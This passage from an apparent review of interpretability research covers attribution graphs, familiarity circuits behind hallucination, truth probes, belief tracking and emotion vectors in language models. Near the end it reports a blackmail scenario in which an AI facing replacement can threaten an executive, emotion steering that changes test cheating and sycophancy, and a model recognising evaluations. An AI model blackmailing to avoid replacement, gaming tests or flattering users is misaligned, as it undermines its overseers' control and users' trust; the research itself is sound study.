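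The swap that produced "Sacramento" is a more demanding test than inhibition. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin", but few would make it output the capital of the state whose features the researchers had inserted. Those features came from the Oakland prompt, so the second step worked with a state that the model had inferred from a different city. Features for places that aren't US states sometimes had to be stronger to change the answer, which suggests that this step is partly specialised for states.

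Arora and colleagues found the same steps in Llama 3.1 8B, using neurons instead of learned features. From 257 neurons that contributed to the answer, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups matching those in Haiku. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas neurons made it name other state capitals. On most of 50 similar questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. Because this study used a different model and unit of analysis, the Texas step is less likely to be an artefact of Anthropic's method.

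Haiku also used an unstated concept in a medical example. It was asked which other symptom to check for in a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and a headache. Features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt didn't name it, and the model suggested visual disturbances. When researchers inhibited those features, the model instead suggested decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile duct disorders it had also represented.

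A model can also use the same concept in tasks that look unrelated. One feature helps Haiku add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. It is also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model can work out a journal's publication year from its volume number. In one citation, replacing this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

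### Knowing a name and knowing an answer

Context can affect how a model handles the limits of its own knowledge. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When Haiku had to continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, the Assistant apologised and said it could find no record of him. Pretraining rewards plausible guesses, but post-training discourages the Assistant from making them.

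The graphs suggest that the Assistant declines by default. Features that respond to the conversation format activate "can't answer" features whatever the question is. If the question contains a name, generic first-name features activate "unknown name" features, which also promote "can't answer". When the name is Michael Jordan, features for the basketball player activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The circuit therefore detects familiarity and treats everything else as unknown, so it does not need to detect ignorance directly.

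When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Inhibiting those features for Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be strong compared with the original activations. The researchers conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

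The same circuit can produce an invented answer when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active. Inhibiting them substantially made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually declined. The name of Josh Batson, an author of the study, didn't activate the "known answer" features, and the model answered that it couldn't name a paper of his.

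Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) had already found related features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active mainly on known items, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another mainly on unknown ones, such as "Turquoise Submarine".

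Steering with the "unknown" feature made the smaller Gemma model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown items, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The features came from autoencoders trained on the base model, yet they affected the chat model's refusals, which suggests that post-training connected an existing signal to a new behaviour.

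Ferrando and colleagues suggest that this could be a form of self-knowledge, though perhaps one limited to recalling facts. They sorted the items by what the model could answer, not by fame, which supports their reading. But fame strongly predicts what a model can answer, so the two are hard to separate in their data. In the Karpathy case, the model recognized the name but couldn't answer the question, and the signal tracked the familiarity of the name.

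Of the five tests for a psychological reading, specificity counts most against self-knowledge here. The evidence for generality is good, since similar features appear in several models and respond to different kinds of items. The causal role also partly fits, because a person who wrongly thought they knew an answer would give one too. Ownership is less of a problem than it is for an emotion in a story, because the signal concerns facts stored in the network itself, although the habit of declining belongs to the Assistant. There is also evidence of ordinary use, since Gemma declined far fewer questions after Ferrando and colleagues altered its weights so that nothing could write to the "unknown" direction.

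This is probably best described as a familiarity signal that the model uses as a rough estimate of what it knows. Lindsey and colleagues are also unsure that it reflects any deeper awareness. They note that the "known answer" features seem to cover more than names, so the Karpathy error may not show the limit of what these features track. A better test would ask many similar questions about obscure facts on famous subjects, and check whether any feature tracks the model's ability to answer rather than the subject's fame.

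### Limits of attribution graphs

The method gave Lindsey and colleagues useful insight on about a quarter of prompts, and the cases above come from that quarter. Even for these, they say, the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The graphs leave attention unexplained and contain correction terms, called error nodes, that nobody can interpret. They are also poor at showing why a feature stayed inactive, which matters for the known-entity circuit, where the team had to compare the Batkin and Jordan prompts to find out what was suppressing the "can't answer" features.

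Researchers also group features by hand. The "Texas" group, for example, includes a feature that is active on text about Texas law and government, which has little to do with Dallas. The team chose its labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, which makes it harder to fit the interpretation to the results. Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is still automatic, because the method holds early activations fixed, which guarantees the predicted effects there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

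Later work partly explains where attention heads attend, which the original graphs left out. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the original graph showed little more than the letter "B" leading to the answer "B". Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to whichever option carries "correct answer" features, and steering those features changed the model's choice. Their method can't yet automatically show why a head ignored the other options. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* also explains where heads attend, without using a replacement model.

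Several groups have rebuilt the attribution-graph method for small open models and reproduced many of the original findings. A joint review of this work, published in August 2025 by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from five organisations, described each graph as a trace of one computation. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. The replacement models used to build the graphs can also split a geometric structure into separate features. Other research suggests that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but attribution graphs of addition show a table of separate features for different pairs of digits. Finding a structure like the helix usually requires comparing many related prompts.

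## What a model takes to be true and what it thinks others believe

Features for Texas show that a model has represented Texas, but not that it takes any particular claim about Texas to be true. "Dallas is in Texas" and "Dallas is not in Texas" involve the same concepts. To find a belief, researchers need to find something in the activations that differs between the two sentences and that the model uses.

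Stored information, the model's own beliefs and its representations of other people's beliefs are easy to confuse. A model trained on much of the internet stores both the misconception that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the correction, since it can produce either. It believes the correction, in a functional sense, if it relies on it when answering questions or planning a visit to parliament. If it then reads that James thinks the capital is Sydney, it has to represent his belief to predict what he will say, but not rely on it elsewhere. Some methods for finding a model's own beliefs have instead found other people's, or something that isn't a belief.

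### The search for a truth direction

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find what a model knows without giving the probe any correct answers, because human labels can be wrong. They turned questions such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average "Yes" activation from one group and the average "No" activation from the other, so that the words themselves wouldn't separate them. The probe then gave each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", and training minimised

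(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when one of them is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always outputs 0.5 gets 0.25, so it can't score well that way.

On average, this probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. The most suggestive result came from UnifiedQA, a model whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one. The probe's accuracy didn't fall, so it seemed to have found knowledge that the model's answers didn't reflect. But most of the other models weren't misled by such prompts, so the researchers couldn't run the same test on them.

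Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the training objective perfectly. Suppose half the questions contain the word "banana". A probe can set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for those questions, and do the reverse for the rest. Both terms of the objective are then zero, even though the probe has only learned to detect whether the word is present.

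This also happened in practice when Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Probes on the model Chinchilla identified the reviewer's opinion no better than chance, and many sorted the prompts perfectly by the random word. In another experiment, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the probes identified her opinion instead of the reviewer's. The researchers had made her opinion hard to ignore by describing her as an expert whose answers everyone copies. The activations still separated positive from negative reviews, but less prominently than they separated Alice's opinions, and the method provided no way to tell which distinction reflected the model's own view.

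Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, went back to labelled examples and used only simple statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They first replaced activations for a false statement about Chicago with those for a true one about Toronto to find which activations mattered. One important group was at the end of the sentence, including the full stop, where the model seemed to summarise the statement. They then used the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements as the truth direction.

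In the two larger Llama 2 models, probes trained to distinguish true from false comparisons between numbers were over 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark also checked that the probes weren't just detecting probable text. The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to detect probable text did worse than chance on statements like this.

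Adding the truth direction also changed the model's judgements. On a scale where 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones, a direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model. A direction from a standard trained classifier scored 0.33, although both detected truth about equally well. However, a direction for probable text scored 0.70, so some of the effect may have little to do with truth. Truth and probability were almost perfectly correlated in the Spanish statements used for this test.

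*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests why a text predictor might separate truth from falsehood. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so recognising one helps to predict the next. A toy transformer trained on such data first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false along a direction in its activations. If large models learn this the same way, the direction may partly measure how reliable the current text is, which isn't quite the same as what the model believes.

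### What truth probes pick up instead

Later studies usually score a probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe gets every comparison backwards.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar sentences but scored about 0 on negated ones, labeling "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences classified both kinds correctly. This probably explains some of the failures on negation that Herrmann and Levinstein found in earlier probes, and it means a study of only one layer can easily mislead.

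Probes had trouble with harder statements at every depth. A probe trained to judge whether exactly two cities in a list of five were in Germany scored 0.82, so the activations contained the answer, but a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Even putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. Poulis and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

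In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found broader transfer in Llama 3.3 70B. A probe trained on any one of five types of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the others. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. A single probe trained on all the data did well on everything, so a general truth direction exists, though probes trained on narrow data can miss it. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist.

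It is less clear that the model uses the general direction. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the specialised directions slightly strengthened the preference for correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction slightly weakened it. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction mixes facts with sycophancy. Still, a direction that detects truth in many settings but does not improve answers meets only some of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief.

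*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that a probe trained only on cases where the model follows its instructions can't distinguish the truth from the answer the prompt prescribes, even if the truth can still be read from the activations. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that probes became less accurate as rewording made statements less probable as text, but negation, which left the statements' probability unchanged, did not reduce accuracy.

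As of November 2026, moving a truth probe to a new dataset is still difficult, according to *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026), and researchers disagree about whether one direction is enough. Truth probes are useful detectors for statements like those in their training data, but none can yet identify a model's beliefs in general.

### How a model keeps track of who believes what

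In a well-known test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child has to predict where Sally will look for the marble. This requires keeping Sally's outdated belief separate from the truth, an ability psychologists call theory of mind.

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how the 80-layer Llama 3 70B answers questions about characters' beliefs in simpler stories. In one story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The instructions state that characters have beliefs only about what they do or observe. The answer to what Carla believes the cup contains is therefore "coffee", while the answer for Bob is "unknown" unless the story adds that he can see what Carla does.

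The model solves this with what Prakash and colleagues call lookbacks. In a lookback, the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the information the model may need later. The other, the pointer, goes to the place where the model needs it, and attention retrieves the information by matching the two. For the question about Carla, the process is roughly as follows:

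1. The model marks characters, containers and drinks by their order. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores the marks for Carla and the cup together with the mark for "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the end of the prompt. Attention matches these with the marks stored at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
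4. Attention then uses "second drink" as a pointer to find the word "coffee" and bring it to the end of the prompt as the answer.

An induction head also finds an earlier word by matching, but it doesn't place the same information at both ends in this way.

The best evidence comes from moving activations between stories. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea, which makes "tea" the correct answer. They took the activation at the end of that prompt and inserted it at the same place in the original. After layer 56, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 test cases, which shows that the activation already held the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which is correct in neither story. At that stage the activation holds "first drink" rather than the word "tea", and the first drink in the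 original story is beer.

The researchers tested the earlier steps in a similar way. Reversing the order of the two sentences leaves every fact the same but changes the marks. When they swapped activations at the drink words between the two versions, matching "beer" with "beer" and "coffee" with "coffee", the model gave the wrong drink. This worked best in layers 33 to 38. Changing the marks at the characters and containers also redirected the answer in layers 20 to 34, if they held the activations at the drinks fixed.

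The model uses another lookback when one character can see the other. Prakash and colleagues took activations from a story where Bob sees Carla's action and inserted them into one where he doesn't. Replacing the activations for the sentence about who sees whom made the model treat Bob as knowing what Carla did when the replacement was in layers 10 to 23. Replacing those for the question and everything after it worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither replacement worked alone, but both together did. This is consistent with the sentence's activations holding an address and the later ones holding a pointer to it, since replacing only one would leave them mismatched. It is less certain what this lookback retrieves, because a story with two characters can't distinguish all the possibilities.

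The intermediate answer "beer" makes this one of the more convincing mechanisms in the field, and the researchers found similar results in two other models and on an existing set of theory-of-mind stories. The mechanism doesn't yet fully explain false belief, because a character in the main stories who can't see has no belief, rather than a wrong one like Sally's. The binding steps would also work for a question about who owns which bicycle. Only the visibility step is specific to what characters know, and the prompt gives the model the rule for that step. Prakash and colleagues warn against treating any of this as evidence of conscious reasoning.

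### When someone else's belief conflicts with the facts

A model that keeps two characters apart may still confuse a character's belief with its own knowledge. In August 2026, Wang, Fang and colleagues described *Mechanist*, a system of AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.7 that proposes hypotheses about language models and tests them. One of its studies compared three kinds of question, which the paper illustrates with the 2026 World Cup final in New Jersey:

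- World Knowledge asks where the final is, with no mention of anyone's opinion. The answer is New Jersey.
- Personal Belief first states that James believes the final is in Los Angeles, and then asks where it is in reality. The answer is still New Jersey.
- Attributed Belief makes the same statement about James and asks where he thinks the final is. Now the answer is Los Angeles.

The name "Personal Belief" is confusing because the question is about the facts, and the person it mentions is mistaken about them. The question tests whether the model still gives the factual answer.

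The system searched Pythia-1B, a small open model, for attention heads that mattered for each kind of question. It then switched off the most important candidates and measured how often the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the alternative.

| Pythia-1B | What is true, despite James's belief | What James believes |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Without one head in layer 4 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
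| Without three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 0.21 | 1.00 |

General text prediction became only slightly worse in both cases, and switching off random heads had little effect. The two abilities therefore depend on different heads. With two possible answers, guessing would score about 0.5, so 0.21 is far below chance. Without the three later heads, the model usually gives James's belief when asked for the fact, and always gives it when asked what James believes.

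Training checkpoints show a similar separation. After 2,000 training steps, Pythia-1B could report James's belief well, but its ability to stick to the facts developed more gradually. Using a small probe to identify the kind of question and then amplifying the matching heads raised accuracy on new facts by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points for a hint in the prompt.

These results show a separation between mechanisms, but the name "belief heads" may overstate what the heads do. Los Angeles is already in the prompt, so the head in layer 4 might help to copy the stated answer without representing that James believes it. The later heads might then suppress the copied answer in favour of a stored fact. A useful control would replace James's belief with a misprinted sign and test whether the same heads affect the answer. The separation is also less clear in the larger models Pythia-2.8B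 and OLMo-7B, where giving the factual answer depended on a group of 25 heads.

Larger commercial models tend to have the opposite problem to a Pythia without its later heads. On a separate multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always gave the right fact, but they correctly reported the other person's belief only 49%, 55% and 69% of the time. Wang, Fang and colleagues compare this to people's tendency to let their own knowledge interfere with judging what someone else thinks. They couldn't examine these models' internals, so the cause may differ from the one in Pythia.

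### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Smolin and Wilder test whether one number per case can predict what a model will do when an observer asks about that case in many different ways. They do not use the model's activations. If a model believes that a patient probably has kidney disease, for example, it should report a high probability, recommend screening, and accept a bet that the disease is present.

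The study tested nine models on kidney disease, the hidden-role game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments, with 500 cases in each area and 16 prompts per case. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. For example, a model might be told to screen a patient if the risk of disease is at least 20%, or told that missing the disease is four times as bad as screening needlessly, or offered a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. All three imply the same 20% threshold for someone who simply maximises the expected result.

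The inferred degree of belief, z, lies between 0 and 1. For each yes-or-no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume

log odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × log odds of z

where β_j is positive. The constants can differ between prompts, which allows some decisions to need more confidence or to be noisier. But a higher z must always make "yes" more likely, and every answer about a case has to come from the same z. Without restrictions like these, a single number could encode almost any behaviour, and a good fit would mean little.

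The researchers inferred z from a model's probability reports and used it to predict held-out decisions. They also inferred z from decisions and used it to predict probability reports. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time. They remained accurate for types of prompt and whole subject areas that the researchers had left out when fitting the formula. Giving each case two numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to framing, and they often needed higher confidence to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

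For the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive performance available from all the other answers. Asking such a model what it believes is therefore often a reasonable way to find out, at least when it has no reason to hide the answer.

Smolin and Wilder also asked whether a belief belongs to the model or to a particular conversation. They had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same patient's case, then asked for a probability several times after each. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. The same model can therefore reach different beliefs about the same patient in different conversations, although those beliefs usually have much in common.

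On an interpretationist view of the mind, a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well by treating it as rational. People who think a belief requires a particular kind of internal state will want more evidence than that. All 16 prompts contain the same patient profile, so a model could work out the risk from scratch for each one and still look coherent. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

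Behaviour is better evidence than a truth probe for whether "belief" is a useful description, because researchers can test many consequences of a belief together. A probe that works on 10,000 sentences doesn't show that the model will bet or plan accordingly. But behaviour can't reveal a belief that a model consistently conceals. If a model gave 16 answers to fit a pretended belief, researchers would infer the pretended belief from them. The same problem arises with evaluation awareness, where a model may represent that it is being tested without saying so.

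Internal evidence can in principle catch such a mismatch, and it can show how a model produces an answer. The lookback experiments distinguish a stored word from a pointer to it, which checking the model's answers alone could not do. Most truth probes are limited because researchers train them on what is true, while a belief can be false. Smolin and Wilder's method could supply a better target by identifying cases where a model's decisions consistently reflect a mistake. Researchers could then check whether a probe's output matches the mistake or the fact. If steering along the probe's direction also changed the reported probability, the recommendation and the bet together, that would be much stronger evidence of a belief than either method has produced alone.

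## How emotion concepts shape behaviour

Steering emotion concepts has produced clearer effects than steering beliefs. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then a leading model. Steering along them changed which tasks the model preferred, how often it cheated on programming tests, how readily it agreed with users, and whether it resorted to blackmail.

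The researchers call this phenomenon functional emotions, meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and depend on internal representations of that emotion concept. The definition leaves open whether the model feels anything, and it is less demanding than some psychologists' criteria for an emotion.

### From stories to emotion vectors

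The method subtracts one average activation from another, but on a larger scale. Sofroniew and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each emotion, 205,200 in all. Many topics were everyday events, such as a neighbour wanting to install a fence. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, thoughts and circumstances. In one "desperate" story, a footballer left out of the national team sends the head coach a 1,200-word email listing her statistics from the last two seasons.

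The researchers ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for an emotion is then

vector = mean activation over its stories − mean activation across all the emotions

The subtraction removed what the stories had in common, but the vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers recorded activations on dialogues with no emotional content and found the directions along which these varied most. They removed the top directions, which together accounted for half the variation, from every emotion vector. For example, if an emotion vector were (3, 4) and neutral dialogues varied mainly along the first axis, the cleaned vector would be (0, 4). The uncleaned vectors gave noisier readings but led to the same qualitative findings. Most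 of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The same method could produce vectors for many other concepts, including hunger and physical pain. The researchers don't claim that the model represents emotion concepts more strongly than others. They are interested in how the model uses emotion concepts.

The vectors passed several basic checks. Across a large collection of other documents, each was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The logit lens showed that the "desperate" vector raised the scores of "urgent" and "bankrupt", while the "sad" vector raised those of "grief" and "lonely". Adding a vector while the model completed the words "He feels" made the matching emotion word more likely. When a user asked "What just happened?", the steered model didn't recount events from the stories, so the vectors had not simply encoded the stories'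 plots.

A vector that detected the vocabulary typical of an emotion might pass most of these checks. Barenholtz (2026) points out in *World Properties without World Models* that banning the word "desperate" doesn't remove the words that usually appear near it. Barenholtz tried to identify emotions in stories using only fixed word embeddings. Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so the test used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another replication had generated with the same prompt. Averaging the embeddings of each story's words picked the right emotion for 41–51% of stories on new topics (guessing would get about 8%), so recognising the emotion in such stories requires much less than a language model.

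Sofroniew and colleagues ran a better test of this by changing only a number in the prompt. A user writes "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain", with X ranging from a safe dose to a deadly one. The researchers measured how active the emotion vectors were at the last token before the Assistant's reply. As the dose rose, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

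In a related prompt, the user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. Early layers showed no systematic difference between the two doses, but in later layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, especially just before the reply. The user is equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector must reflect a danger the user hasn't noticed. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word embeddings can't test results like this one or the steering results, and expects these results to provide the best evidence about the model itself.

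It is less clear how finely the vectors distinguish between emotions. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) applied the same method to Google's Gemma 2 27B before post-training. The vectors generally picked out emotional passages, but most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content. A patent for a combustion engine ranked highly for both. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20 passages, and 16 fear-related vectors together behaved like a single detector for a racing heart. These are extreme cases from one collection of text, and Claude's vectors may be more precise. Even so, the 171 vectors may not represent 171 separate emotions.

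### How the emotions are arranged

Similar emotions have similar vectors. In Sonnet 4.5, fear lies close to anxiety, while joy and sadness point in roughly opposite directions. An automatic method sorted the vectors into ten groups, putting most anger words together and most joy words together. A smaller group combined "proud" and "smug" with "greedy" and "vengeful".

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for the directions along which the 171 vectors differ most. The first accounts for 26% of the variation and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. Psychologists call this valence, meaning how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. The second accounts for 15% and separates serene and reflective states from angry and playful ones, which roughly matches what psychologists call arousal. For 45 of the emotions, these positions could be compared with people's ratings from an earlier study,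 and the correlations were 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal.

This arrangement is the study's most widely copied result, but Sofroniew and colleagues don't find it particularly surprising and treat it as a sanity check. They expect that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might show something similar. Hollowell tested this in Gemma. The static token embeddings, before the first layer, already correlated with human valence ratings at 0.48, and the correlation rose to 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the network. For arousal, it rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Much of the valence structure is therefore already in the embeddings, while most of the arousal structure comes from later layers.

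In a second replication, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*) had two smaller open models each write a set of stories.

| Model | Source | Correlation with human valence ratings | Correlation with human arousal ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sofroniew and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 27B, without post-training | Hollowell | 0.72 | 0.67 |
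| Apertus-8B | van der Ben and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | van der Ben and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The last two rows somewhat overstate the results, because they show the best layer for each measure and the better of the two sets of stories. With the stories Apertus wrote, the arousal correlation never rose much above 0.2 in either model. Hollowell's arousal figure also depends on using all 171 emotions and a fairly late layer. With random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. Hollowell therefore counts only valence as replicated.

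The models also differ in where valence appears. In Gemma-4-E4B, the match with human ratings peaked at layer 16 of 42 and collapsed soon afterwards on one set of stories. In Apertus-8B, the match was close to zero for the first half of the network and then rose sharply. Measuring at a layer that works well in one model could therefore miss the same structure in another.

### Steering what the model prefers

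These correlations don't show that a model uses the vectors. To test whether it does, Sofroniew and colleagues first measured Sonnet 4.5's stated preferences among 64 activities. They asked it to choose between every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 comparisons, and converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

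Separately, the researchers asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured how strongly the emotion vectors activated on the words describing it. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo ratings at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74. But the model's favourite activity, openly admitting when it might be wrong, barely activated "blissful". Working on something boring had a low rating but activated "blissful" more than most activities did.

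The researchers then steered the model only on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the scale used in chess, a player with a 212-point advantage should win about 77% of the time, and one with a 303-point disadvantage about 15%. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of steering closely followed the correlation measured without steering (r = 0.85). This agreement is good evidence that the vectors are involved in the model's ordinary choices.

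However, the steering was strong, at half the typical size of the residual stream. When the researchers asked the model to describe activities under similar steering, its descriptions changed. With the "blissful" vector at a strength of 0.3, it called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At higher strengths, it became less able to identify the activity. Some of the change in preferences may therefore come from a change in how the model interpreted the activities.

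The effect also seems to depend more on valence than on the particular emotion. Emotions that Claude rated as more positive tended to have vectors that correlated more strongly with preference (r = 0.76). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that positive valence makes an option attractive than that bliss in particular does. Later results on misconduct show clearer differences between emotions.

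### Whose emotion a vector tracks

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight user messages that each called for a reply with a different emotional tone from the message. In one, a user has ignored chest pains for weeks and is sure they are nothing to worry about. Emotion readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with those just before the Assistant's reply (r = 0.11). The later readings correlated more strongly with the emotion in the reply (0.87, compared with 0.59 for the earlier ones).

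The vectors seem to track the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming words. When Claude writes a story, for example, they follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's at the end, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the study for general readers. If a text describes one friend as calm and another as anxious and later mentions one of them again, that friend's emotion reappears in the later layers. Models retrieve a character's beliefs in a similar way when a question requires them.

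The researchers generated dialogues between a person and an AI, giving each speaker a random emotion, to separate the emotions of the two speakers. They found one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another, almost at right angles to it, for the emotion of the other speaker. The vectors from the stories are closer to the first set. When the researchers steered the model's reply to a simple greeting with the vector for "I am afraid", it wrote that it didn't know what to do and needed help. With the vector for "the other speaker is afraid", it told the user they were safe. Steering with the vector for "the other speaker is angry" made it apologise.

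The model represents the Assistant's emotion when the Assistant speaks with nearly the same vectors it uses for the user's emotion when the user speaks. These vectors also stayed much the same when the researchers replaced the two speakers with generic characters. The weakest part of the case for a psychological reading is therefore the claim that the emotions are the Assistant's own. The vectors can influence what the Assistant does, but the researchers found no "afraid" vector reserved for the Assistant. Whether the Assistant's states are also states of the network is a separate question.

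### The search for a lasting state

A person who has just received terrible news usually stays sad while reading out a recipe. The story vectors don't persist like this, so Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a representation that does. They generated dialogues in which a character has one of 15 emotions and shows it, hides it, talks about something neutral, tells a story with a different mood or discusses other people. They then trained a classifier to identify the character's emotion from the model's activations while that character speaks.

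On held-out dialogues, the classifier was right 71% of the time when the character showed the emotion and 76% of the time when the character hid it. When the topic was neutral, it was right 39% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But it failed on ordinary documents, where its output was very weak and the passages that activated it most had little recognisable emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

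Failing to find a lasting emotional state doesn't prove that the model has none. The state might not lie along a single direction, or the model might store the relevant information earlier in the text and retrieve it through attention when needed.

In the same dialogues, the researchers found vectors for emotions that a situation implies but a speaker doesn't express. The anger version is active when people say things like "I am not angry". The researchers call these "emotion deflection" vectors because steering suggests that they represent deflection rather than hidden emotion. When the researchers steered a frightened character with the fear version, he denied being afraid. Steering with these vectors also had little or no effect on blackmail, which a vector for concealed anger might be expected to increase. When users insulted the model, the anger deflection vector was active during its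 calm replies, and the ordinary "angry" vector wasn't.

### Desperation and blackmail

The best-known experiment uses a scenario from earlier safety research. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company. Alex learns from the messages that another AI system is about to replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, is having an affair. Alex can accept the decision or threaten to reveal the affair.

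The researchers ran this experiment on an earlier, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5. The final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to be useful, and never blackmailed anyone in it. The results therefore show how the vectors can affect that snapshot's behaviour, but the blackmail rates provide little evidence of what users of the released model would have encountered.

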